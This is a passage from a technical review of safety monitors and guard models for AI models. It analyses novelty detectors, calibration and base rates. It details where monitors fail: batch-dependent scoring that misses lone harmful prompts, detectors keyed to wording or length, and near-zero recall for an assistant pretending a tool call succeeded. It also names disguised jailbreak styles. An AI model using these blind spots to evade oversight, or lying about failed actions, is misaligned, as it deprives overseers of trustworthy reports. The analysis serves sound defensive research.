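|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 80.3% | 82.7% | 99.4% |
| Davidson | 77.2% | 89.5% | 99.1% |
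| AdvBench | 42.5% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 67.2% | 68.2% | 86.2% |
| HarmBench | 56.0% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 37.9% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| BeaverTails | 22.1% | 85.3% | 60.8% |
| XSTest | 45.0% | 84.2% | 58.0% |

T3's AUROC falls from over 99% on posts to about 60% on two of the other collections, where a guard model trained on labelled harms does far better. The nearest-neighbour detector does worse than chance on four of the six collections of requests, so it tends to rate those harmful requests as more typical than the safe prompts. Detectors that respond partly to form would probably produce this pattern, although the collections also differ in subject and in how blatant the harm is.

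The results also depend on how varied the safe examples are. When the safe prompts came only from Alpaca, a single collection of instructions, Mahalanobis distance separated them from toxic text with an AUROC of 94.4%. With the broader mixture of safe prompts, the AUROC fell to between 62% and 73% on the six collections of toxic text. A narrow set of safe prompts is easy to separate from almost anything else, but a real assistant receives a much wider range of them.

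The multilingual results have the same weakness. On one benchmark, T3's AUROC is between 97.7% and 98.2% in all 14 languages, and Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content affects embeddings in a way that doesn't depend on language. But they don't describe a matching set of harmless prompts in each language. Without one, a detector that flags foreign text, as one density-based monitor did with harmless Swahili, could get equally consistent scores.

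### Sharper tests

The safe and harmful prompts are more alike in WildGuardMix and OR-Bench. The table shows each detector's AUROC and the share of harmful prompts it misses when it accepts 95% of safe ones. The WildGuardMix figures are for the hand-labelled part of the dataset.

| Detector | WildGuardMix AUROC | WildGuardMix missed | OR-Bench AUROC | OR-Bench missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3, one-class support vector machine | 88.8% | 36.6% | 93.4% | 25.2% |
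| T3, Gaussian mixture | 86.2% | 38.1% | 91.1% | 22.2% |
| DuoGuard | 73.7% | 84.5% | 93.1% | 43.5% |
| PolyGuard | 78.4% | 76.9% | 87.2% | 53.2% |

T3 beats both guard models on WildGuardMix, but a detector can still score better on this test by flagging unusual wording. Ganguly and colleagues count a prompt as harmful if it is labelled harmful or written in an adversarial style, so a harmless request in adversarial wording counts as harmful. The safe examples again come from the general instruction collections, so the test doesn't measure whether T3 accepts WildGuardMix's harmless prompts.

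OR-Bench is a better test because both halves come from the same benchmark. Its safe prompts mention sensitive subjects and often provoke unnecessary refusals, such as a request to analyze stereotypes about Polish people. T3's best AUROC is almost the same as DuoGuard's, although T3 misses fewer toxic prompts at the chosen threshold. LlamaGuard misses only 14.8%. T3 also had an advantage because its reference set was fitted to 3,500 safe prompts from OR-Bench, so this isn't a test of one general model of safe text. The results do show that safe examples alone can be useful when they closely match the traffic.

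Ganguly and colleagues also report a test in which T3 and every other method they tried had an AUROC of about 50%, no better than chance. The test used HH-RLHF, which contains pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred by a human rater and one rejected. Ganguly and colleagues treated the preferred answers as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. They attribute the result to the safe data, which include lists of profanities, and note that the answers in a pair often have nearly identical embeddings. The test is harsh because a rejected answer is not necessarily harmful, but it shows that a typicality score helps little when both kinds of text have the same source and subject. The appendix also lists HH-RLHF among the sources of safe prompts for the main tests, although the main text names only the other three.

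They contrast this with attacks from HILL, a method that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions. T3 separates 46 of these attacks from 250 held-out safe prompts with an AUROC of 98%. But the attacks share a distinctive framing, so T3 may be detecting that framing instead of the hidden request. Adding harmless student questions with the same framing to the test would help show which it detects.

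T3 therefore performs worse the more the harmful text resembles the safe text. This fits the gain of only about eight points in average recall on Feng and colleagues' benchmark, where many prompts are ordinary, although the metrics aren't directly comparable.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) criticise safe-only training in a related setting, where an assistant must stay within a specialised field. They say an earlier method, which trains a small language model from scratch only on text from that field, generalises poorly because the training is so limited. They propose starting from a pretrained model instead.

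### Scoring a single prompt

T3's recall and coverage measures need a batch of new prompts, because each prompt's ball extends to its neighbours in that batch. A prompt that arrives alone has no such neighbours, and Ganguly and colleagues give no rule for scoring it.

The composition of the batch matters more than its size. Suppose the batch is as large as the reference set and k = 5. For a safe prompt in a safe batch, each nearby prompt is equally likely to come from the reference set or from the batch. Coverage is zero only if all five nearest prompts come from the batch, which happens about 3% of the time (1/2⁵).

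If an offensive post is in a batch of similar posts that are 100 times as dense around it as the reference prompts, the probability of zero coverage is (100/101)⁵, or about 95%, so the post stands out. In a batch of safe prompts, the probability for the same post drops back to 3%, because the reference prompts and the rest of the batch come from the same distribution. The nearest prompt is then equally likely to come from either, however strange the post is.

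The same argument applies to T3's recall measure. Recall and coverage have exactly the same distributions for a lone harmful prompt among safe ones as for a safe prompt, so neither is informative by itself. When many similar harmful prompts arrive together, the two measures in effect compare the batch's density with that of the safe data. T3 can make this comparison only because the benchmark supplies many examples of the new harm at once.

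An ablation shows how much T3 relies on the two measures that depend on the batch. Its published error rate on four test sets is between 0.1% and 1.6% with all four measures, but between 21% and 35% with only the other two, precision and density. The higher range is probably a better guide to how T3 would handle a rare harmful prompt. The ablation evidently uses different settings from the main experiment, where the full method has an error rate of 16.7% on RealToxicityPrompts, one of the same collections.

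Ganguly and colleagues also built T3 into vLLM, a program for running language models, to check answers as the model wrote them. This added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. The experiment measured only speed, not detection. It used batches of 32 and 1,000 safe examples, which T3 would split into halves of 500. On safe text, the recall measure averages k divided by the batch size, so it would be about 16 times as high in a batch of 32 as in a half of 500. Unless the software corrects for this, ordinary text could look unusual.

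A developer could score each prompt together with a fixed set of safe prompts, which would give the prompt neighbours and keep the batch size constant. But this would recreate the case in which recall and coverage are uninformative. A monitor could instead pool recent traffic and look for clusters, which might catch a wave of similar attacks but not the first attack.

### Learning from the prompts it flags

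Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard, which uses novelty as a reason to retrain. It isn't a model of safe text alone, because they train GPT-2, a small language model, on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts. They then use 17,176 known jailbreaks to teach the model to separate ordinary prompts from unfamiliar ones. A prompt counts as unfamiliar if its embedding is too far, by Mahalanobis distance, from both the safe mean and the unsafe mean.

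The test set had 1,050 prompts disguised by ten kinds of jailbreak and 954 ordinary prompts. The detector caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. It therefore wrongly flagged about 33 ordinary prompts, or 3.5% of them. The threshold was the 99th percentile of distances in the training data, not in held-out data, which may explain why this rate is well above 1%.

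Some of the detector's success may reflect prompt length. Yang and colleagues kept only training prompts shorter than 100 characters, to match the usual queries of a toll-road company's customers. Several jailbreaks wrap the request in a long story or a block of code, so a detector could flag many of them for their length without representing any harmful content.

Once AdaptiveGuard flags a prompt, it updates a small set of added parameters so the model learns to block similar ones. Yang and colleagues withheld 50 prompts of each kind for testing and updated the model on the rest one at a time. AdaptiveGuard reached its best blocking rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard, and its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed near 85%. The Base64 and Zulu attacks, which changed the encoding or the language, took longer to learn.

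This is a fast response, but every unfamiliar prompt in the experiment was unsafe, and the updates used only jailbreaks that the detector had flagged correctly. A real service would also flag harmless prompts in Zulu. If the guard model learned from those as attacks, it could start blocking all prompts in Zulu, and neither published measure would reveal the problem. A person or another reliable check needs to label flagged prompts before the guard model learns from them.

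### Scoring the prompt with the response

T3 and AdaptiveGuard were tested mainly on prompts, but the same prompt can lead to a safe or an unsafe answer. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) therefore joins the embeddings of the prompt and the response. A question about killing a child, for example, may concern a violent crime or a child process in an operating system, and the response often shows which.

PROOD also differs from T3 by modelling examples both inside and outside a category that the developer names, such as "harmful or illegal". A language model writes 200 prompts that fit the category and 200 that don't. PROOD generates responses to them and fits one Gaussian to each group. Its score is the log of the ratio between the two densities. To limit the number of parameters, it treats all dimensions as uncorrelated except for matching dimensions of the prompt and the response.

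A two-class density-based classifier can classify a conversation with high confidence even when it is far from both classes, and someone has to specify the harm in advance.

On AdvBench, PROOD's AUROC is 97.9%, compared with 82.1% for COOD, a detector that uses only the prompt. Tint attributes the improvement to PROOD's use of responses, but COOD also computes its score differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. COOD's published AUROC and its published false positive rate of 7.8% at 95% recall also can't both be right. With that false positive rate, the ROC curve would stay at or above 95% recall for the remaining 92.2% of its width, so the AUROC would be at least 87.6%.

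The response might also help because a refusal is evidence that the request was harmful, but a successful jailbreak produces no refusal. PROOD would be more useful for new kinds of unsafe behaviour if it could detect a mismatch between a response and what came before it, such as a claim of success after an error message. Its published tests cover unanswerable questions, toxic requests and adversarial prompts, but not this kind of deception. It also uses at most the first 20 tokens of a response and treats any undecided case as acceptable, so it would miss a lie that came later.

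## Can any of these scores be read as a probability of harm?

None of these scores is a probability of harm for an input unlike the training data. The class probability covers only the classes in the training data, and a density or distance does not measure harm. Adding an unknown class to Bayes' rule would require that class's prior probability and density, which the training data do not provide.

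### Bayes' rule with an unknown component

Suppose that conversations come from three sources. Known kinds of safe conversation have prior π_s and density f_s, and known kinds of unsafe conversation have π_u and f_u. Everything else has prior π₀ and density g, and a share ρ of it is harmful. The three priors sum to one, and Bayes' rule gives

P(unsafe | x) = (π_u f_u + π₀ρg) / (π_s f_s + π_u f_u + π₀g).

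Let η be the ordinary class probability of "unsafe", which ignores the unknown component. Let w be the unknown component's share of the total density at x, π₀g divided by the denominator above. The formula then becomes a weighted average:

P(unsafe | x) = (1 − w)η + wρ.

Where g dominates, w is close to 1 and the probability of harm is close to ρ. The developer can't estimate ρ from labelled data from the known classes, because a service where every unknown input is harmless and one where every unknown input is harmful could have exactly the same labelled data. Even if the developer knew w, they could only conclude from those data that the probability of harm is between (1 − w)η and (1 − w)η + w.

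On the four-point line, suppose π₀ is 1% and g is a Gaussian centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 5.

| x | Class probability η | Unknown share w | Possible probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5% | 49.7% to 50.3% |
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.7% to 1.2% |
| −3 | 0.0001% | 30% | 0% to 30% |
| −5 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% | 0% to 99.9% |
| −10 | 10⁻¹⁵ | Nearly 100% | 0% to 100% |

At x = 2 the labels disagree, but the unknown component hardly matters. At x = −10 the labelled data rule out nothing.

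Unlabelled traffic can help to estimate w, because any density that the known classes don't account for must come from the unknown component. It can't help to estimate ρ, which the repaired classifiers instead fix in advance, either at the unsafe share of the training set or, when they output a uniform distribution over two classes, at 50%.

Using a single ρ is also a simplification, because harmless jokes in Swahili and lies about failed function calls can both be unfamiliar. If the two were equally common, a monitor that gave each a 50% probability of harm would match the average rate of harm, but its estimate would be too high for every joke and too low for every lie.

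*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) draws a similar distinction for models that make predictions from tables of data. Here, "harm" means lost accuracy. Accuracy falls only if a shift moves more inputs into the region where the model makes mistakes, so a large shift elsewhere does not reduce it. The paper therefore suggests reporting two numbers together, one for whether the data have shifted and one for whether the shift hurts accuracy.

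### A million conversations

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 contain a new kind of unsafe behaviour and the rest are safe. Its monitor has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 46%, roughly the published average for Feng and colleagues' 9B guard model with both density scores.

| Conversations | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and unsafe | 46 | 54 | 100 |
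| Safe | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 46 of the 10,045 alarms are real, so the probability of harm given an alarm is 0.46%, or about 1 in 218. An alarm still multiplies the odds of harm by 46 (the recall divided by the false positive rate), but those odds were only about 1 in 10,000 to begin with.

The 46% is an overestimate because the published average includes familiar harms. The guard model with Mahalanobis distance had 2.7% recall on pretended or failed function calls. At that recall, the probability of harm after an alarm would be 0.03%. With both density scores, recall on those calls was below the false positive rate, so this kind of harm would be slightly less probable after an alarm than before it.

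For half the alarms to be real at 46% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 22,000. With conformal p-values, the developer would need nearly 22,000 safe calibration conversations to flag anything at that rate.

### Estimating ρ from audits

Reviewers could check a random sample of alarms and count the harmful cases. In the example above, a sample of 200 would contain 0.9 harmful cases on average, with a 40% chance of containing none. Reviewers would need to check about 2,200 alarms to find ten harmful cases.

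Such an audit estimates the harmful share of all alarms, which isn't quite ρ, because many alarms come from ordinary safe conversations near the threshold. To estimate ρ, reviewers would have to sample cases that fit the known classes poorly, where w is close to 1. If 4 of 200 such cases were harmful, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 5%.

That estimate would describe only the novelties that had already arrived. If the unknown component contains several kinds of novelty, then

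ρ = Σ_j a_j ρ_j,

where a_j is the share of kind j and ρ_j is the harmful share within it. Suppose nearly all of last month's unfamiliar conversations were in a newly supported language, and 2% were harmful. If the developer then connects the assistant to a new tool, most unfamiliar conversations may involve failed calls, and the assistant may lie about half of them. Last month's audit has no information about those conversations, however many cases the reviewers checked.

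*UniGuard* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of unfamiliarity, including familiar content in a new data format and new ways for the assistant to break the rules in a familiar format. An audit could count each kind separately. A low rate of harm among new formats is little reason to expect a low rate among new kinds of violation.

Audits also change the ρ they measure. Once reviewers have labelled a novelty and the developer has retrained the guard model on it, that novelty belongs to a known class and no longer counts towards the ρ of the unknown component.

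Auditing the alarms can't show how many harms the monitor misses. In the example, the 54 missed cases are spread among 989,955 unflagged conversations, so reviewers would have to read about 18,000 of them, on average, to find one.

### A probability, a p-value and a ranking

A probability of harm is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so 1% of the conversations assigned a 1% probability should turn out to be harmful. A p-value and a ranking score mean different things and need different data.

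| Output | Meaning | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probability of 1% | 1% of inputs with this value are harmful | Labelled harmful and safe inputs in realistic proportions |
| p-value of 1% | At most 1% of safe inputs look this unusual | Safe inputs like those the monitor will see |
| Ranking score | Inputs with higher scores come first | Labelled cases, to test whether the order is useful |

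A p-value of 1% does not mean a 99% chance of harm. In the example, a monitor that flagged every conversation with a p-value of at most 1% could have the same false positive rate, and each alarm would then have a 0.46% chance of being real.

Good ranking and calibration don't imply each other. Dividing every probability by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes the probabilities far too low. A monitor that gave every conversation in the example a 0.01% probability of harm would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones.

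Bayesian neural networks measure uncertainty by allowing the network's weights to vary, and their output has the same limitation. One version considers only changes to the weights that leave the predictions on the training data unchanged. For small changes and a single output, the variance of the prediction at x is then

v(x) = σ² ‖(I − P) J(x)‖².

Here J(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, P projects onto the directions spanned by the training examples' gradients, and σ² is the assumed variance of each weight before training. The output's variance is zero at every training example and positive at new inputs whose output depends on the weights in a way that no combination of training examples does. Where it is positive, averaging over the permitted weights reduces overconfidence by moving the class probability towards 50%.

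However, doubling σ² doubles the variance everywhere without changing any prediction on the training data. The variance is therefore a novelty score whose scale depends on the assumed value of σ². It measures how much the network's answer could have differed, and it could be as high for a harmless joke in an unfamiliar language as for a dangerous instruction.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

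Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. If a guard model is 95% confident in each of 100 predictions and 80 are correct, its ECE is 15%.

Early measurements found guard models poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses. WildGuard's ECE on individual prompt collections ranged from 4.4% to 33.8%. It classified jailbreak prompts well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its ECE on them was 34.9%.

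Liu and colleagues also gave the guard models a prompt consisting of a single space. WildGuard assigned it a 99.5% probability of being safe, while one version of Aegis-Guard assigned it 29.4%. A blank prompt contains nothing to judge, so the difference must come from the models' training and instructions. A guard model's default answer is therefore no better a guide to ρ than a repaired Parzen classifier's.

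Recalibrating on one dataset did little to improve calibration on the others. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on XSTest, a small collection of prompts designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. This lowered the first Llama Guard model's ECE from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but only from 68.1% to 66.7% on a collection of plainly harmful requests.

More recent guard models are better calibrated on familiar kinds of harm. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that robustness training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40% on one standard benchmark. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for a guard model that outputs only a label, and 1.5% after adjusting one temperature parameter. The same paper tested a guard model that writes out its reasoning first. That model's scores were almost useless for ranking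 inputs near a strict threshold, because 99.8% of them were at zero or one. At a 1% false positive rate, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

LLaDA-Guard, from Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, is close to a density-based classifier. It hides parts of a text and measures how well a language model can restore them, once under the label "safe" and once under "unsafe". The difference between the two estimated log-likelihoods is

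s(x) = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe),

and Bayes' rule with equal priors turns this into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Across seven benchmarks that were not used in training, its average ECE was 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard 8B and 9.51% for Llama Guard 3. Lek and colleagues also ran LLaDA-Guard as an ordinary classifier that predicts the label directly, but they compared only the accuracy of the two versions. It is therefore unclear how much of the better calibration comes from comparing likelihoods.

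Assuming equal priors can make the output far too high for real traffic. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is unsafe, an output of 99% corresponds to a probability of only about 1%, even if both likelihoods are exactly right. A developer can correct for this when the frequency of known harms is available.

Like other class probabilities, this output doesn't measure how likely the text is under either class. Lek and colleagues point out that their main training objective allows both likelihoods to be low, as long as the correct label's is higher. They add a term that rewards a high likelihood under the correct label, but the final probability still depends only on the difference between the two.

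In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) give the clearest evidence that scores can remain useful for ranking on new data even when they are poorly calibrated. They trained models to predict whether a guard model's verdict was correct, then tested each on a dataset left out of its training. The best-calibrated model had an ECE of 20.6% and an AUROC of 78.1%. They recommend using the scores to rank verdicts for further checking, not as estimates of accuracy. The test didn't require the models to handle wholly new kinds of harm, because several of the 13 datasets contain similar requests or attacks.

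### ProbGuard

ProbGuard predicts the risk of an unsafe response while the assistant is still writing it. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, define the risk as the probability that the assistant will go on to produce an unsafe response from its current state. They estimate it by sampling 16 continuations and having a trained judge mark each as safe or unsafe:

estimated risk = number of continuations marked unsafe / 16.

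They then train ProbGuard to predict this fraction without sampling. Its input includes the assistant's 50 most probable next tokens at each step so far, weighted by their probabilities, which retains some information about what else the assistant might have written.

After ten steps, ProbGuard's ECE averaged 3.7% over three assistants and three datasets, ranging from 0.7% to 9.9%. For Qwen3-8B on one dataset, its ECE was 2.5%, compared with 9.8% for the best of 13 other methods. According to the paper's abstract, ProbGuard had the best calibration in all nine settings, but in one of them ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE, 9.4% against ProbGuard's 9.9%. The comparison also favours ProbGuard because it was trained to predict this fraction, whereas many of the other methods were built to classify text.

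These figures measure agreement with the judge, not with the true frequency of harm. On one test set, the judge marked 94.4% of unsafe responses and 5.8% of safe ones as unsafe. If those rates held everywhere and the true risk were C, the average estimate would be

0.058 + 0.886C.

A conversation with no risk would then have an average estimate of 5.8%. The error could be much worse for a new kind of harm. If the judge didn't detect the lie about the playlist, it would mark every continuation as safe. The estimated risk would then be zero, and ProbGuard could predict that estimate perfectly, even if the assistant lied in every continuation.

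Huang and colleagues took their training and calibration prompts from the same three collections, although no prompt appears in both sets. They report no calibration test on unseen kinds of harm. They did test six jailbreak methods on prompts from two other collections, where the largest version of ProbGuard reduced every attack's success rate to at most 1%. That is a strong result for blocking attacks, but it doesn't show whether ProbGuard's risk estimates matched the observed frequencies. The test also doesn't measure false alarms, because all its prompts were harmful.

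### Why good calibration doesn't carry over

Suppose a guard model is perfectly calibrated on familiar data, so that a share c of the familiar inputs with score c are harmful. New inputs then arrive. They make up a share w_c of all inputs with that score, and a share ρ_c of them are harmful. The true frequency of harm at score c becomes

(1 − w_c)c + w_cρ_c,

which differs from c by w_c(ρ_c − c). If 10,000 familiar conversations have a score of 1%, and 100 new ones with the same score are harmful half the time, the overall frequency rises only to 1.5%. For the new conversations themselves, the score is wrong by 49 percentage points.

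Temperature scaling can't correct this, because it gives the same new score to every input that had the same old score. It could raise every 1% score to 1.5%, but it can't separate the new conversations from the familiar ones.

A low ECE on real traffic could hide the problem completely. If a guard model gave all one million conversations in the earlier example a zero probability of harm, it would miss all 100 harmful ones, but its ECE would be only 0.01%.

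Some methods do preserve calibration when the data change. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports lower calibration error under covariate shift. Like NUQ, its method assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. That assumption may hold when users change how often they ask about each topic, but not when a new harm appears that the guard model can't distinguish from safe conversations.

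A direct test would leave one kind of harm out of training, mix examples of it with safe conversations in a stated proportion, and compare the predicted probabilities with the observed frequencies. The seven failure types in Feng and colleagues' benchmark would suit this test. The result would still depend on the chosen proportion, so a single ECE value wouldn't be enough.

### What a monitor can report

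A monitor can justifiably report three outputs if it keeps them separate. The invented values below show what it might report for the lie about the playlist.

| Output | Example | Supported interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability among known classes | 0.3% unsafe | If the conversation belongs to a known class, it is probably safe |
| Novelty score | p-value of 0.4% | Few safe conversations in the calibration data look this unusual |
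| False-alarm rate | 1% | The threshold flags about 1% of safe conversations like those used to set it |

The first value needs a correction if known harms are rarer in real traffic than in the training set. The other two need to be reported with the date and source of the calibration data, because the rate can change when users or languages change. An audit could also include the share of recent alarms that involved harm, with a confidence interval and the period it covers.

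Multiplying the first two values, or subtracting the p-value from 1, wouldn't produce a probability of harm. A developer who needs that probability has to choose a value for ρ and say that it is an assumption.

The decision to review an alarm can rest on costs instead. If reviewers always recognise the harm, a review is worthwhile when

probability of harm > cost of a review / cost of a missed harm.

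At the example's 0.46% probability of harm, reviewing every alarm is worthwhile if missing a harm is more than 218 times as bad as doing a review. For an unfamiliar kind of conversation, the developer can use the same rule to calculate how large ρ would have to be for review to be worthwhile, and then judge whether a value that high is plausible.
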